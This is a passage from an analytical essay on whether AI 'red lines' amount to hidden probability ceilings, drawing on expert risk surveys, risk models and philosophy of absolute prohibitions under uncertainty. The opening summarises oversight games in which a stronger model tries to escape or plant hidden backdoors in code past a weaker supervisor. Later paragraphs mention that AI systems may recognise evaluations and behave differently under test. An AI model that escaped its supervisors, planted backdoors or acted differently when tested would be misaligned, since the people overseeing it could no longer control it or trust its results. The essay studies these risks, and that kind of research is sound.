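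The team then used ratings from a public chatbot comparison site to work out how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. This let them estimate how a Guard would do against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher. They also considered oversight in stages, in which the Guard supervises a slightly stronger model, which supervises a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the stages' probabilities.

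Even with the best number of stages, supervision succeeded only 9.4 percent of the time in Wargames, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code, 13.5 percent in Mafia and 51.7 percent in Debate. Tegmark's figure may come from the failure rates in the first three games, which are all close to 90 percent. However, Engels and colleagues don't claim in the main text that there is a 90 percent chance of losing control of a real system, and the games can't establish such a probability. They warn that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that it would be premature to draw conclusions from the high escape rates in Wargames. They also note that most of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would be obvious to a human reviewer.

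The game results are also conditional, since they estimate how often supervision fails if somebody builds a system that far ahead of its supervisors and the system tries to escape. Comparing them with a ceiling on extinction requires several more estimates. Suppose that in a given year there is a 20 percent chance that a company builds such a system, a 10 percent chance that the system tries to escape, a 90 percent chance that it succeeds, and a 10 percent chance that its escape leads to extinction. The probability of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0018, or about 1 in 550. This is far below 90 percent but still 180,000 times Russell's looser ceiling. Lowering the 90 percent to 50 percent would only roughly halve the result, whereas any of the other three guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

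### What experts currently estimate

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey in late 2025 using three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The survey covered 24 categories of risk, and each expert estimated severity only for the categories they knew about. For each of these, they divided their probability for 2025 to 2030 among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers chose a five-year period because it is short enough for grounded judgements and long enough to include risks that are only now emerging.

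The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations do nothing new about AI risk. When they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts instead, they still put five risks above 10 percent and none below 5 percent.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new efforts | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
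| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10 percent were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

At a constant rate, a 10 percent probability over five years is about 2.1 percent per year, or 88 percent over a century. The yearly figure is about 200 times a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year, and it applies to each of the 18 risks separately.

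Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from their figures for individual risks. Adding the figures doesn't work, since eighteen risks at 10 percent add up to 180 percent. Treating the risks as independent gives an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18), but they aren't independent. The categories overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. One underlying cause, such as a reckless race between companies, could also produce several catastrophes at once. If the figures are taken at face value, the probability of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, but it could be almost anything above that.

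There are good reasons to treat the figures with caution. The researchers describe them as summaries of expert belief and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent mark. The participants specialise in AI risk, so they probably include few people who think it is negligible. The definition of catastrophe is also broad, and Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

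Even lower estimates of AI risk can still exceed a ceiling. Saeri and colleagues also cite a tournament whose forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Spread over the 75 or so years that remain, this is about 1 in 2,500 a year, or 40,000 times Russell's looser limit.

### Whose probability counts

A treaty could appoint a panel to estimate the risk, but the choice of members might determine the estimate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe ranging from 99 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun). Field also surveyed 111 AI experts and found two opposing views of AI, as a controllable tool and as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, on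 a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents 3.57. The exact numbers aren't reliable, because the survey included only about ten safety researchers and nine in ten invitees didn't reply, but the gap is large enough that countries would dispute who sits on the panel.

Suppose that they settle on five assessors, and that the ceiling is 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) per year. The assessors report yearly probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Whether the world complies depends on how the treaty combines them:

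| Rule | Result | Under the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | About 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) | About 2.2 × 10⁻² | No, by a factor of 22 |

Each rule has a reasonable defence. The arithmetic mean is the correct probability if each assessor is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors, which seems sensible when assessors disagree by orders of magnitude. A single extreme estimate has little effect on the median.

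The rules also differ in how much power they give each assessor. Under the arithmetic mean, one assessor who answers more than 0.5 percent puts the combined estimate over the ceiling, even if the other four answer zero. Under the geometric mean, one assessor who answers exactly zero makes the combined estimate zero, whatever the others answer. The median is over the ceiling only if at least three of the five answers are. This gives governments an incentive to appoint assessors who will slant their estimates.

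The averaging rule matters a great deal for AI, though it matters less when estimates are close together, as they may be for an industry with a long record of accidents. The headline figures of Saeri and colleagues are arithmetic means, so a minority of very worried experts could have raised them considerably.

### What risk models can supply

Assessors can describe a way in which AI could lead to a catastrophe, divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates, instead of asking people directly for a final probability. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on this kind of modelling, describe a method by Murray and colleagues. The modellers begin with the historical level of a harm, such as damage from cyberattacks. Experts then use AI systems' scores on standard tests to estimate how much AI changes the number of attackers, their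 chance of success at each step and the damage they do. A computer simulation combines these estimates into a range for the expected damage per year.

Models like this can already help a regulator choose between safeguards, because they show which step is hardest for an attacker. Even if two models give different estimates of the total damage, the same safeguard may reduce it most in both. The workshop participants also thought that combining several weak sources of evidence could give estimates accurate to within an order of magnitude. But a government that has to comply with a ceiling needs to know the total, which the models are weakest at estimating.

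Modellers can only include the scenarios they think of. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may therefore produce only a lower bound on the risk, whereas showing that the risk is below a ceiling requires an upper bound. For example, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the risk from three kinds of cyberattack doesn't rule out a much larger risk from a fourth.

Another problem is that most models assume the steps are independent. If a terrorist group must get through four independent steps, with a 1 in 10 chance at each, its chance of getting through all four is 1 in 10,000. But if an AI system that can help with one step can help with all of them, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities do tend to rise together. Modelling the connections is laborious, because a model with ten parameters has forty-five pairs that might be related.

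There is also no good way to check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but AI hasn't yet caused the catastrophes that these models describe. Loss of control doesn't even have close historical parallels. Much of the input therefore comes from expert judgement, which brings back the disagreements that the model was supposed to resolve. Some researchers have tried using language models as substitute experts, which is cheaper but relies on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI.

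At a discussion that the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute organised during the AI Action Summit, some participants objected that frontier AI changes constantly, has many uses and offers little data on past incidents. Others gave the usual reply that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The US Reactor Safety Study, the main early attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor catastrophe, came out in 1975, when commercial reactors had been running for less than twenty years. The study had few serious accidents to draw on, so it broke possible accidents down into smaller events and combined their probabilities.

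This is a good argument for setting provisional targets and improving the models, since waiting for a record of catastrophes would defeat the purpose. It is a weaker argument for using a ceiling to judge compliance today. The reactor engineers could study pumps and valves that failed often enough for them to estimate failure rates, and they could list most of the ways a failure might spread. Developers can't yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, and the same model may write poems in one place and run a power grid in another. The workshop participants were also concerned that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them, so even a long record of good test results might not show how often the systems fail in use.

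## Whether a red line is a hidden risk tolerance

If good test results can't show how often an AI system will fail in use, they can't show that it will never do what a red line forbids either. This suggests an argument that every red line is a probability ceiling in disguise:

1. Nobody can be certain that an AI system will never cross a red line.
2. A regulator who approves any system therefore has to accept evidence that falls short of certainty.
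3. With that level of evidence, some systems that cross the line will get through, and one of them may cause a catastrophe.
4. So the regulator tolerates some probability of catastrophe, whether or not anybody has worked it out.

Russell hopes to make step 1 false one day. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk at a meeting of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, he called for systems that come with formal mathematical guarantees. But a proof applies to a description of a system. A proof that a program never copies its own files assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe, that "copies" covers everything the treaty meant, and that no employee copies the files by hand. These assumptions may be very likely to hold, but they aren't certain. For current language models, the OECD.AI article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers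 "probably" can't prove compliance.

A regulator could also avoid step 2 by approving nothing, but then she is enforcing a ban on all advanced AI.

### Calculating an implied tolerance

Suppose that a red line forbids systems that can substantially help someone make a pandemic pathogen, and that a regulator tests every system before release. All the figures are invented. Of every 1,000 systems tested, 50 are over the line. The tests catch 90 percent of these and produce no false positives. The regulator therefore approves 955 systems, of which 5 (about 0.52 percent) are over the line. If 1 percent of systems over the line cause a catastrophe, each approved system has a chance of about 0.0052 × 0.01 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ of causing one. A regulator who approves twenty systems a year accepts about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from each year's approvals.

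This is the rule's *implied tolerance*, the probability of catastrophe that remains when people follow and enforce the rule as written, even though the rule names no number. Tests that caught 99 percent of violators would lower it to about 1 in 9,500 a year. If the catastrophe were extinction, testing alone would meet Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million a year only if it missed no more than about one violator in a million.

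The calculation so far leaves out harm from systems that really do comply. Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science, UC Berkeley* that red lines are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. If each compliant system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in some way the red line doesn't cover, the total annual risk would roughly triple, to about 1 in 330.

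The implied tolerance also depends on things that the regulator doesn't control, such as how many developers submit dangerous systems:

| Share of submitted systems over the line | Share of approved systems over the line | Chance of catastrophe from twenty approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 5% | 0.52% | About 1 in 950 |
| 20% | 2.4% | About 1 in 200 |

The red line and the tests are the same in every row, but the risk in the last row is 24 times that in the first. A ceiling would require the regulator to demand better tests as developers became more reckless, whereas a red line with a fixed test lets her keep using that test while the risk grows. Calling the resulting risk a tolerance is therefore a stretch, since nobody chose it and it can change without anyone noticing.

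### What advocates say about proof

Campaigners for red lines accept more of this argument than one might expect. The OECD.AI article calls red lines "non-negotiable prohibitions", but it also compares them to the safeguards that prevent reactor meltdowns and plane crashes. It says developers should demonstrate compliance "with high confidence", and it cites nuclear power, where operators must prove extremely low failure probabilities before running a plant. This comparison only makes sense if some chance of failure is low enough to accept. The article adds that regulators can set the required level before anyone knows how to meet it, because the level should depend on what humanity needs for its protection, not on what developers can achieve.

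The article does reject one simple way to measure that level. Suppose a tester gives a model 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and never gets instructions for making a pathogen. She can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts would produce them (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). But a terrorist searches for a prompt that works instead of choosing at random, and once somebody finds one, everybody can use it. The article therefore calls for models to behave well for "essentially all human inputs". There is still some probability that somebody finds a working prompt, so this doesn't refute the disguise argument, but deliberate searching makes that probability much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a pump.

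Russell is the most explicit, saying in the FAR.AI talk that red lines are meant to demand "high confidence statements" from industry, with the burden of proof on the developer. He also suggested a violation detector that nobody can remove and an off switch as a backup, which would be of little use if the proof were certain to hold.

In January 2026, Russell apparently gave different tolerances for different harms. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of a webinar, reports that he thought AI systems impersonating humans might be acceptable once a month, whereas the standard for extinction should be perhaps 1 in 100 million per year, a rate 1.2 billion times lower. The summary is second-hand, but it fits his call in the NDTV interview for acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Koch's *The men who made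 AI think it might kill us all* likewise reports that he wants developers to show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he also told an audience that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", which implies a numerical standard.

Yet Russell also talks like an absolutist. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he responded to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Russell said the right question was what the "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing a system are, and he described a barrier across a track that a developer may cross only after demonstrating that its system is safe. His example was aircraft certification, which relies partly on numerical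 limits. An absolute precondition is compatible with a risk tolerance, because a regulator can require developers, without exception, to show that a probability is low.

Other advocates are less precise. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community" and called for responses when "risk thresholds are crossed". Tse gave no probabilities, and he argued for red lines on the precautionary principle because the future of AI is so uncertain. So although his wording sounds like a risk tolerance, he may have used "risk" just to mean a kind of danger. Russell's views may not be typical, since he is one of the few people known to want both prohibitions and numerical limits.

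### Red lines that stand in for a risk

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) defines a "red line event" as one whose expected value would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay the adoption of AI. The expected loss from a type of disaster is its yearly frequency multiplied by the average damage, and the regulator acts when the total estimated loss exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a ban applies when the expected loss exceeds $10 billion a year, and the only serious danger is an attack on the power grid that would cost $2 trillion. If analysts think the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $2 billion and there is no ban. If they become alarmed and say 1 in 100, the expected loss is $20 billion and the ban applies. Carpenter and colleagues worry about this kind of overestimate. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios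 and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each, so that the people who imagine a disaster don't also decide how likely it is.

If "red line" means this, then red lines are disguised risk tolerances by definition. But while Carpenter and colleagues treat a red line event as a reason to prohibit something, the *Global Call* signatories use "red line" to mean the prohibition itself, which applies whatever the underwriters think.

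The argument is more informative about rules that forbid a capability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that AI companies' capability thresholds use capabilities "as a proxy for risk". Some companies treat a threshold as a point at which development or release must stop, much like a red line. Others use a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards. In both cases, a company presumably picks a capability because it thinks the risk beyond that point would be too high without further action. That is a judgement about probability and severity, even if the company never writes it down.

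The proxy can be poor, though, because a capability line applies whether or not a developer vets its customers. Ziosi and colleagues complain that capability thresholds often neglect such context, including who the likely attackers are, and that this makes it harder to decide how strong safeguards should be. So even if the drafters of a capability line had a tolerance in mind, the line won't hold the risk at that level once circumstances change.

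### Acts and outcomes

A defender of red lines could reply that a prohibition governs what people do, not what happens afterwards, so adopting one involves no claim about the probability of catastrophe.

This works well for many red lines on how AI is used. A president either gives an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons or doesn't. If the rule forbids it, she can obey with certainty without estimating anything, and any remaining risk of nuclear war comes from other causes or other people.

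It works less well for behaviour red lines, because the forbidden act is done by an AI system. A developer can't simply decide that its model will never copy itself without permission. It can only decide whether to train and release the model, given what it knows about how the model is likely to behave. A rule the developer can follow therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough, which is step 2 of the disguise argument.

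### The murder law

Another reply compares red lines to criminal law. Suppose a city knows that, with its current police budget, there will be about fifty murders next year. It could prevent ten of them by hiring more detectives, but it spends the money on schools. In some sense the city has accepted those ten murders, but it hasn't permitted any. A murderer couldn't use the fact that the total was under fifty as a defense. By the same reasoning, a regulator whose tests miss one violator in ten doesn't thereby permit those violations.

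I think this is right about what the law permits.

But most people don't need a licence to go outdoors, whereas the OECD.AI article and Russell both call for someone to approve AI systems in advance. A closer comparison is an official who issues gun licences and knows that about 1 in 190 of the people she approves will commit a murder. She hasn't authorised any murders, but she has authorised the sale of every one of those guns, and the victims' families could reasonably ask why her background checks weren't stricter.

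The risk tolerance comes from how much evidence a regulator requires before approving a system, not from the prohibition itself. The argument that a red line is a hidden risk tolerance is therefore right only about the approval decision. Two countries with identical red lines could have very different implied tolerances if one tests more carefully.

### Refusing to trade

A red line may also express a refusal to accept a risk in exchange for any benefit. Its supporters might say that no amount of money or scientific progress would justify releasing a system that helps people cause pandemics, and that calling this a "tolerance" misdescribes their position.

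But a ceiling can express the same refusal. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, a company whose system would raise the risk to 1 in 5,000 can't get permission by showing that the system would also cure cancer. Both forms rule out cost-benefit analysis, in which a large enough benefit can justify any risk. They differ in what the parties refuse to accept whatever the benefit, which is the forbidden act under a red line and any risk above the limit under a ceiling.

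Trade-offs are also hard to keep out of enforcement. Suppose a stricter test would catch 99 percent of violators instead of 90 percent, but would delay every approval by a year and wrongly reject a third of the harmless systems. A regulator who keeps the weaker test accepts some extra danger in return for more AI products sooner. She can refuse to approve any system she knows is over the line, but she still has to decide how hard to look. Some philosophers think a duty can be absolute even when nobody can be sure of fulfilling it, and this reply depends on whether they are right.

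### Doing without an agreed estimate

The strongest reply is that governments can adopt a red line without agreeing on any probability. In the invented example, one government might believe that 1 in 100 violators would cause a catastrophe and another that only 1 in a million would, yet both could agree on the same prohibition and tests. The implied tolerance would be about 1 in 1,000 a year by the first government's estimate and about 1 in 10 million a year by the second's.

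A red line implies a different risk tolerance for each set of beliefs about the probabilities, and for a government that has no estimate, it may not imply one at all. The disguise argument shows only that anyone who supplies the missing probabilities can calculate a tolerance.

Carpenter and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the implied tolerance exists as a useful number. They divide possible disasters into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their method can put a probability on the first two groups but not on the third, and they argue that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. An implied tolerance, like the results of many risk models, may therefore be only a lower bound.

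A red line still depends partly on estimates of risk. Parties that forbid self-replication presumably do so because they think it is more likely to end in disaster than the behaviors they allow. They also have to choose between tests that catch 90 percent of violators and tests that catch 99 percent. But a rough sense that something is very dangerous is enough for the first decision, and they can settle the second by bargaining, without agreeing on why a particular test is good enough.

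### A ceiling is a red line too

A probability ceiling can also be described as a red line in disguise. A rule that the yearly probability of a catastrophe must not exceed 1 in 10,000 is a prohibition with a sharp boundary, since it forbids 1 in 9,000 whatever the benefit of accepting the extra risk. The upper of the two UK nuclear limits that Ziosi and colleagues cite is a red line of this kind. Under those limits, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

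Nobody can be certain that the risk is below a ceiling, either. Suppose a regulator accepts a country's claim that it complies if she is 95 percent confident that its yearly risk is under 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that the risk models are wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100, that possibility alone contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the ceiling. A ceiling can therefore imply a higher risk tolerance than the number in the treaty.

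The regulator could fix this by including her doubts about the models in the estimate before she compares it with the ceiling. She would then need to estimate how likely the models are to be wrong, and by how much, which is roughly the information that governments don't need if they use a red line.

### The same risk under different rules

A red line and a ceiling can leave the same *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all prohibitions and safeguards. Suppose one treaty bans systems that help make pathogens, another caps the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, and both leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a pandemic each year. The treaties are equally good for the potential victims, but they still differ in what they authorise.

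If a terrorist gets past a system's safeguards and uses it to make a pathogen, the developer may have complied with a probability ceiling throughout, but under a red line the system was illegal from the start. A certificate from the regulator means only that the regulator's tests missed the violation, although a court might excuse a developer who honestly relied on it.

The treaties also differ on what counts as a breach. If an inspector discovers that a company has released a forbidden system to ten careful researchers, the company has crossed the red line even though nobody was hurt. Russell's Senate statement says that such systems should come off the market immediately. Under the ceiling treaty, the discovery might raise the estimated risk from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 1,190, which is still legal. But if terrorists become more interested in biology and the estimate rises to 1 in 800, the world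 is over the ceiling even though no developer has done anything new and nobody has crossed the red line.

If Russell's remark about impersonation once a month is read as a standard for approval, a developer must show that its system will rarely impersonate anyone. The standard doesn't have to permit the first impersonation each month. Similarly, aviation regulators can certify an aircraft that has a small chance of crashing and still treat every crash as a failure.

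The two rules require people to justify different things. Under the red line, a developer has to show that its system lacks the forbidden ability, and it can't argue that the ability is harmless because its customers are trustworthy. Under the ceiling, it can make that argument, so the regulator has to assess the customers as well as the system. Governments that set a ceiling also have to defend the number they chose, which may be painful in public. With a red line they can avoid naming a number, but they still have to defend their tests. If the tests miss one violator in ten, somebody will eventually ask why that is good enough, and it is hard to answer sensibly without saying something about how likely a catastrophe is.

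## How absolute prohibitions deal with uncertainty

A regulator deciding how many violations her tests may miss faces a problem that moral philosophers have argued about for decades. Some of them believe in absolute prohibitions, which make certain kinds of act wrong however much good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he didn't commit. A judge who agrees with her must acquit a defendant she knows to be innocent, even if convicting him would prevent a riot. But this prohibition doesn't settle what the judge should do with a defendant who is only probably guilty.

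According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, ethical debates about cases with known outcomes, such as a trolley that will certainly kill either one person or five, often suggest principles that are hard to extend to uncertain cases.

### Any chance, certainty or a threshold

The strictest rule forbids an act if there is any chance that it is of the prohibited kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this rules out far too much. Under this rule, no court could convict anybody. And if breaking a promise is also absolutely wrong, every action is wrong, because any action might break a promise the person made years ago and forgot.

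The most lenient rule forbids an act only if the act is certain to be of the prohibited kind. Since almost nothing is certain, the prohibition would almost never apply. Under a ban on punishing the innocent, for example, a judge could convict a defendant who is 99 percent likely to be innocent if punishing him did enough good.

Some absolutists try to rescue the strict rule by prohibiting only intentional harm. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, a pilot may never bomb civilians to frighten their government into surrendering, but he may sometimes bomb a weapons factory even though he expects the blast to kill civilians nearby. People usually know what they are trying to do, so the pilot may be able to be certain that he isn't breaking the rule. However, Huemer points out that the doctrine doesn't help when the doubt is about the victim. The judge intends to punish the defendant but doesn't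 know whether he is innocent.

The remaining option is *threshold absolutism*, which holds that a large enough benefit can justify a risk below some threshold, but no benefit can justify a risk above it. The judge, for example, might convict only if the chance of innocence is below 1 percent. One objection is that any particular number seems arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why there should be nothing wrong with a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise if a 28 percent chance is strictly forbidden.

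One could avoid the sudden jump by letting wrongness increase with the probability. Lazar (2017) argues that harming someone is objectively worse if the act was more likely to harm an innocent person. On this view, a demolition worker who kills somebody does something worse if she had heard voices in the building than if she had good reason to think it was empty. But this doesn't determine how likely a death must be before she must stop work.

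### An argument for 50 percent

Tarsney defends thresholds by deriving one. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house at the same time. He can't reach her to ask, and he would enjoy the game more. If the duty to keep promises is absolute, breaking one is the worst possible outcome and keeping one is the best. Suppose there is exactly a 50 percent chance that he promised:

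| Chance of an outcome at least as good as... | If he paints | If he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% |
| Seeing the game without having promised | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach two of them. Decision theorists say that such an option *stochastically dominates* the other, and it is hard to see any reason to choose the dominated one. If the chance of a promise falls to 49 percent, the game has a 51 percent chance of reaching the third level and painting has only a 49 percent chance, so painting no longer dominates. The 50 percent threshold therefore follows from the ranking of the outcomes rather than from anyone's choice.

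The resulting threshold is much too lax for serious matters. Few people would want a judge to convict someone who is 49 percent likely to be innocent. Tarsney replies that stochastic dominance only sets a minimum level of caution, which other principles could raise. The threshold can also fall when there is more uncertainty. If the man's team has a 1 in 3 chance of losing, and he would hate to watch that, the threshold drops to 40 percent. But Tarsney admits that it is natural to want more caution about killing than about white lies, and that this pushes absolutists towards weighing probability against severity, which they wanted to avoid.

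### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise an objection that doesn't depend on where the threshold is. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. She believes it is right to kill someone who is trying to murder ten people, but absolutely wrong to kill someone who is endangering them by accident. She doesn't know whether either skier means to kill anyone.

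Suppose her threshold is 10 percent and each skier has an independent 9 percent chance of being innocent. She may shoot the first skier, and she may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91² ≈ 17 percent, so she may not shoot both.

The problem gets worse with more acts. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and someone performs 1,000 independent acts that each have a 0.9 in 1,000 chance of violating the prohibition. Each act is permissible, but the chance of at least one violation is about 1.8 in 1,000 after two acts, which is already above the threshold, and 1 − 0.9991^1000, or about 59 percent, after all 1,000.

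Two permissible acts can add up to an impermissible one without paradox. Huemer imagines a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if she cuts both. Cutting one wire changes what happens when she cuts the other, but shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is innocent. As Lee-Stronach puts the objection in *Morality, Uncertainty*, the verdict on the same conduct seems to depend on whether one describes the acts individually or collectively.

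### Which acts belong together

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence, so that the bystander may shoot either skier but not both. Huemer reads Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) roughly this way, and objects that the rule would shut down the courts. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent, and juries are so careful that each conviction carries only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the defendant is innocent. The country could still convict only about 1,000 people before it had to stop.

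It is also unclear whose acts should count. If all juries' convictions count together, each conviction anywhere in the country raises the standard of proof for the next one. If each juror's record counts separately, a juror who once accepted a 4 percent chance of convicting an innocent person might need more proof than the juror next to her.

Tarsney takes the opposite approach and judges every choice by itself. He argues that this fits absolute duties, which don't allow people to trade one violation against another. If lying is absolutely wrong, it is wrong to tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later. On his approach, if each shot is right when judged by itself, it is also right to take both.

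But Jackson and Smith also suppose that the bystander is skilled enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that she is still making two choices, because she could have spared either skier. If she can only hit both or neither, however, she has a single choice with a 17 percent chance of killing an innocent person, so she must let all twenty people die. Whether she may fire the bullet therefore depends on whether she could have fired two bullets instead. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive and concedes that he has not worked out how to tell where one choice ends and another begins.

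Tarsney accepts this cost because he thinks every absolutist has to draw a strange line somewhere. Most people would accept a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Suppose someone takes 1,000 such risks over her life, each with a different potential victim. Now suppose she takes them all at once, and then suppose she does so by pressing a single button. She is almost certain to kill somebody, and on average she will kill ten people and save 10,000. If she may press that button, it is hard to explain why she may not kill exactly ten people, whose names she knows, to save the same 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least bad place for an absolutist to object is the step where the thousand choices become one.

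*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) avoids the skier dilemma by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 9 percent chance of dying innocent, but the combined 17 percent isn't a risk that any one person faces. The same reasoning permits a large justice system, which is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year but exposes each person to only a small risk.

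The reply still requires a way to group acts that endanger the same person, since two risks just below the threshold can together exceed it. Huemer's more serious objection is that the reply does not account for how many people are in danger. He imagines a threshold of 10 percent and a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each saving many more lives than it takes.

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian.
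- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10 percent chance that all of them are innocent civilians and a 90 percent chance that none are.
- He can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

The soldier may not shoot the brother, because that would put one person's risk 0.1 percentage points over the threshold. But he may destroy a city that the computer picks, because nobody has more than a 10 percent chance of living in it.

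### Weights instead of thresholds

Huemer's own solution is to replace absolute prohibitions with a very large but finite weight against the forbidden act. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight *W*, a probability *p* of that violation has weight *p* × *W*. Suppose only saving 1,000 lives could justify killing one innocent person. Then saving more than one life could justify a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone.

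With this rule, it doesn't matter how one groups the acts. A thousand acts with a 0.9 in 1,000 chance each have a total weight of 0.9*W*, whether one adds them up individually or treats them as a single plan. But a large enough benefit can justify even a certain violation. Tarsney thinks the duty then loses most of what made it distinctive.

Other philosophers keep the prohibition absolute by giving it *lexical priority*, which works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only when the first ones are the same. The judge would choose whatever minimises the expected number of prohibited acts, and would consider benefits only to break ties. Lee-Stronach proves that such a rule can avoid both the grouping problem and the absurdity of forbidding every option, because a person whose options are all risky may take the least risky one. But even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any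 benefit, so the judge would still have to acquit everybody, since an acquittal never punishes an innocent person.

Lee-Stronach also describes a milder version in which the value of benefits has an upper limit. For example, if avoiding a violation is worth 100 points, and benefits can approach but never reach 90 points however many people they help, then no benefit can justify a certain violation. But a benefit of 1 point can justify a 0.9 in 1,000 chance of a violation, because the expected loss is only 0.09 points. Lee-Stronach defends the limit on the grounds that doing good is worth less, or nothing, if one does it by wronging somebody.

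However, this version seems to bring back the grouping problem. The points against a thousand of these acts total 90. If the limit applies to each act separately, their benefits total 1,000 points and all of them are permissible. If it applies to the whole series, the benefits count for less than 90 points and the series is wrong.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, combines a threshold with weights. An agent gives each outcome a "duty value", discards any act whose expected duty value is too low, and then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. If the duty value reflects the number of victims, this rule could prohibit a small chance of killing a million people but allow the same chance of killing one. Someone must still set a cut-off, and therefore decide which acts to assess together.

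### A right not to be put at risk

The reply from individual objections raises the question of what people are entitled to object to. If everyone has a right not to be killed, they might also have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. A threshold of zero would rule out ordinary activities such as driving past a pedestrian.

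Nozick considered letting people take such risks on condition that they compensate anyone they harm. This makes sense for a broken fence, but nobody can compensate the dead, and human extinction would leave nobody to make or receive payments. The people creating the risk could instead pay everyone in advance for accepting it. If each of 8 billion people wanted $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, this would cost $8 trillion. Some people would refuse at any price, and young children can't consent to the risk.

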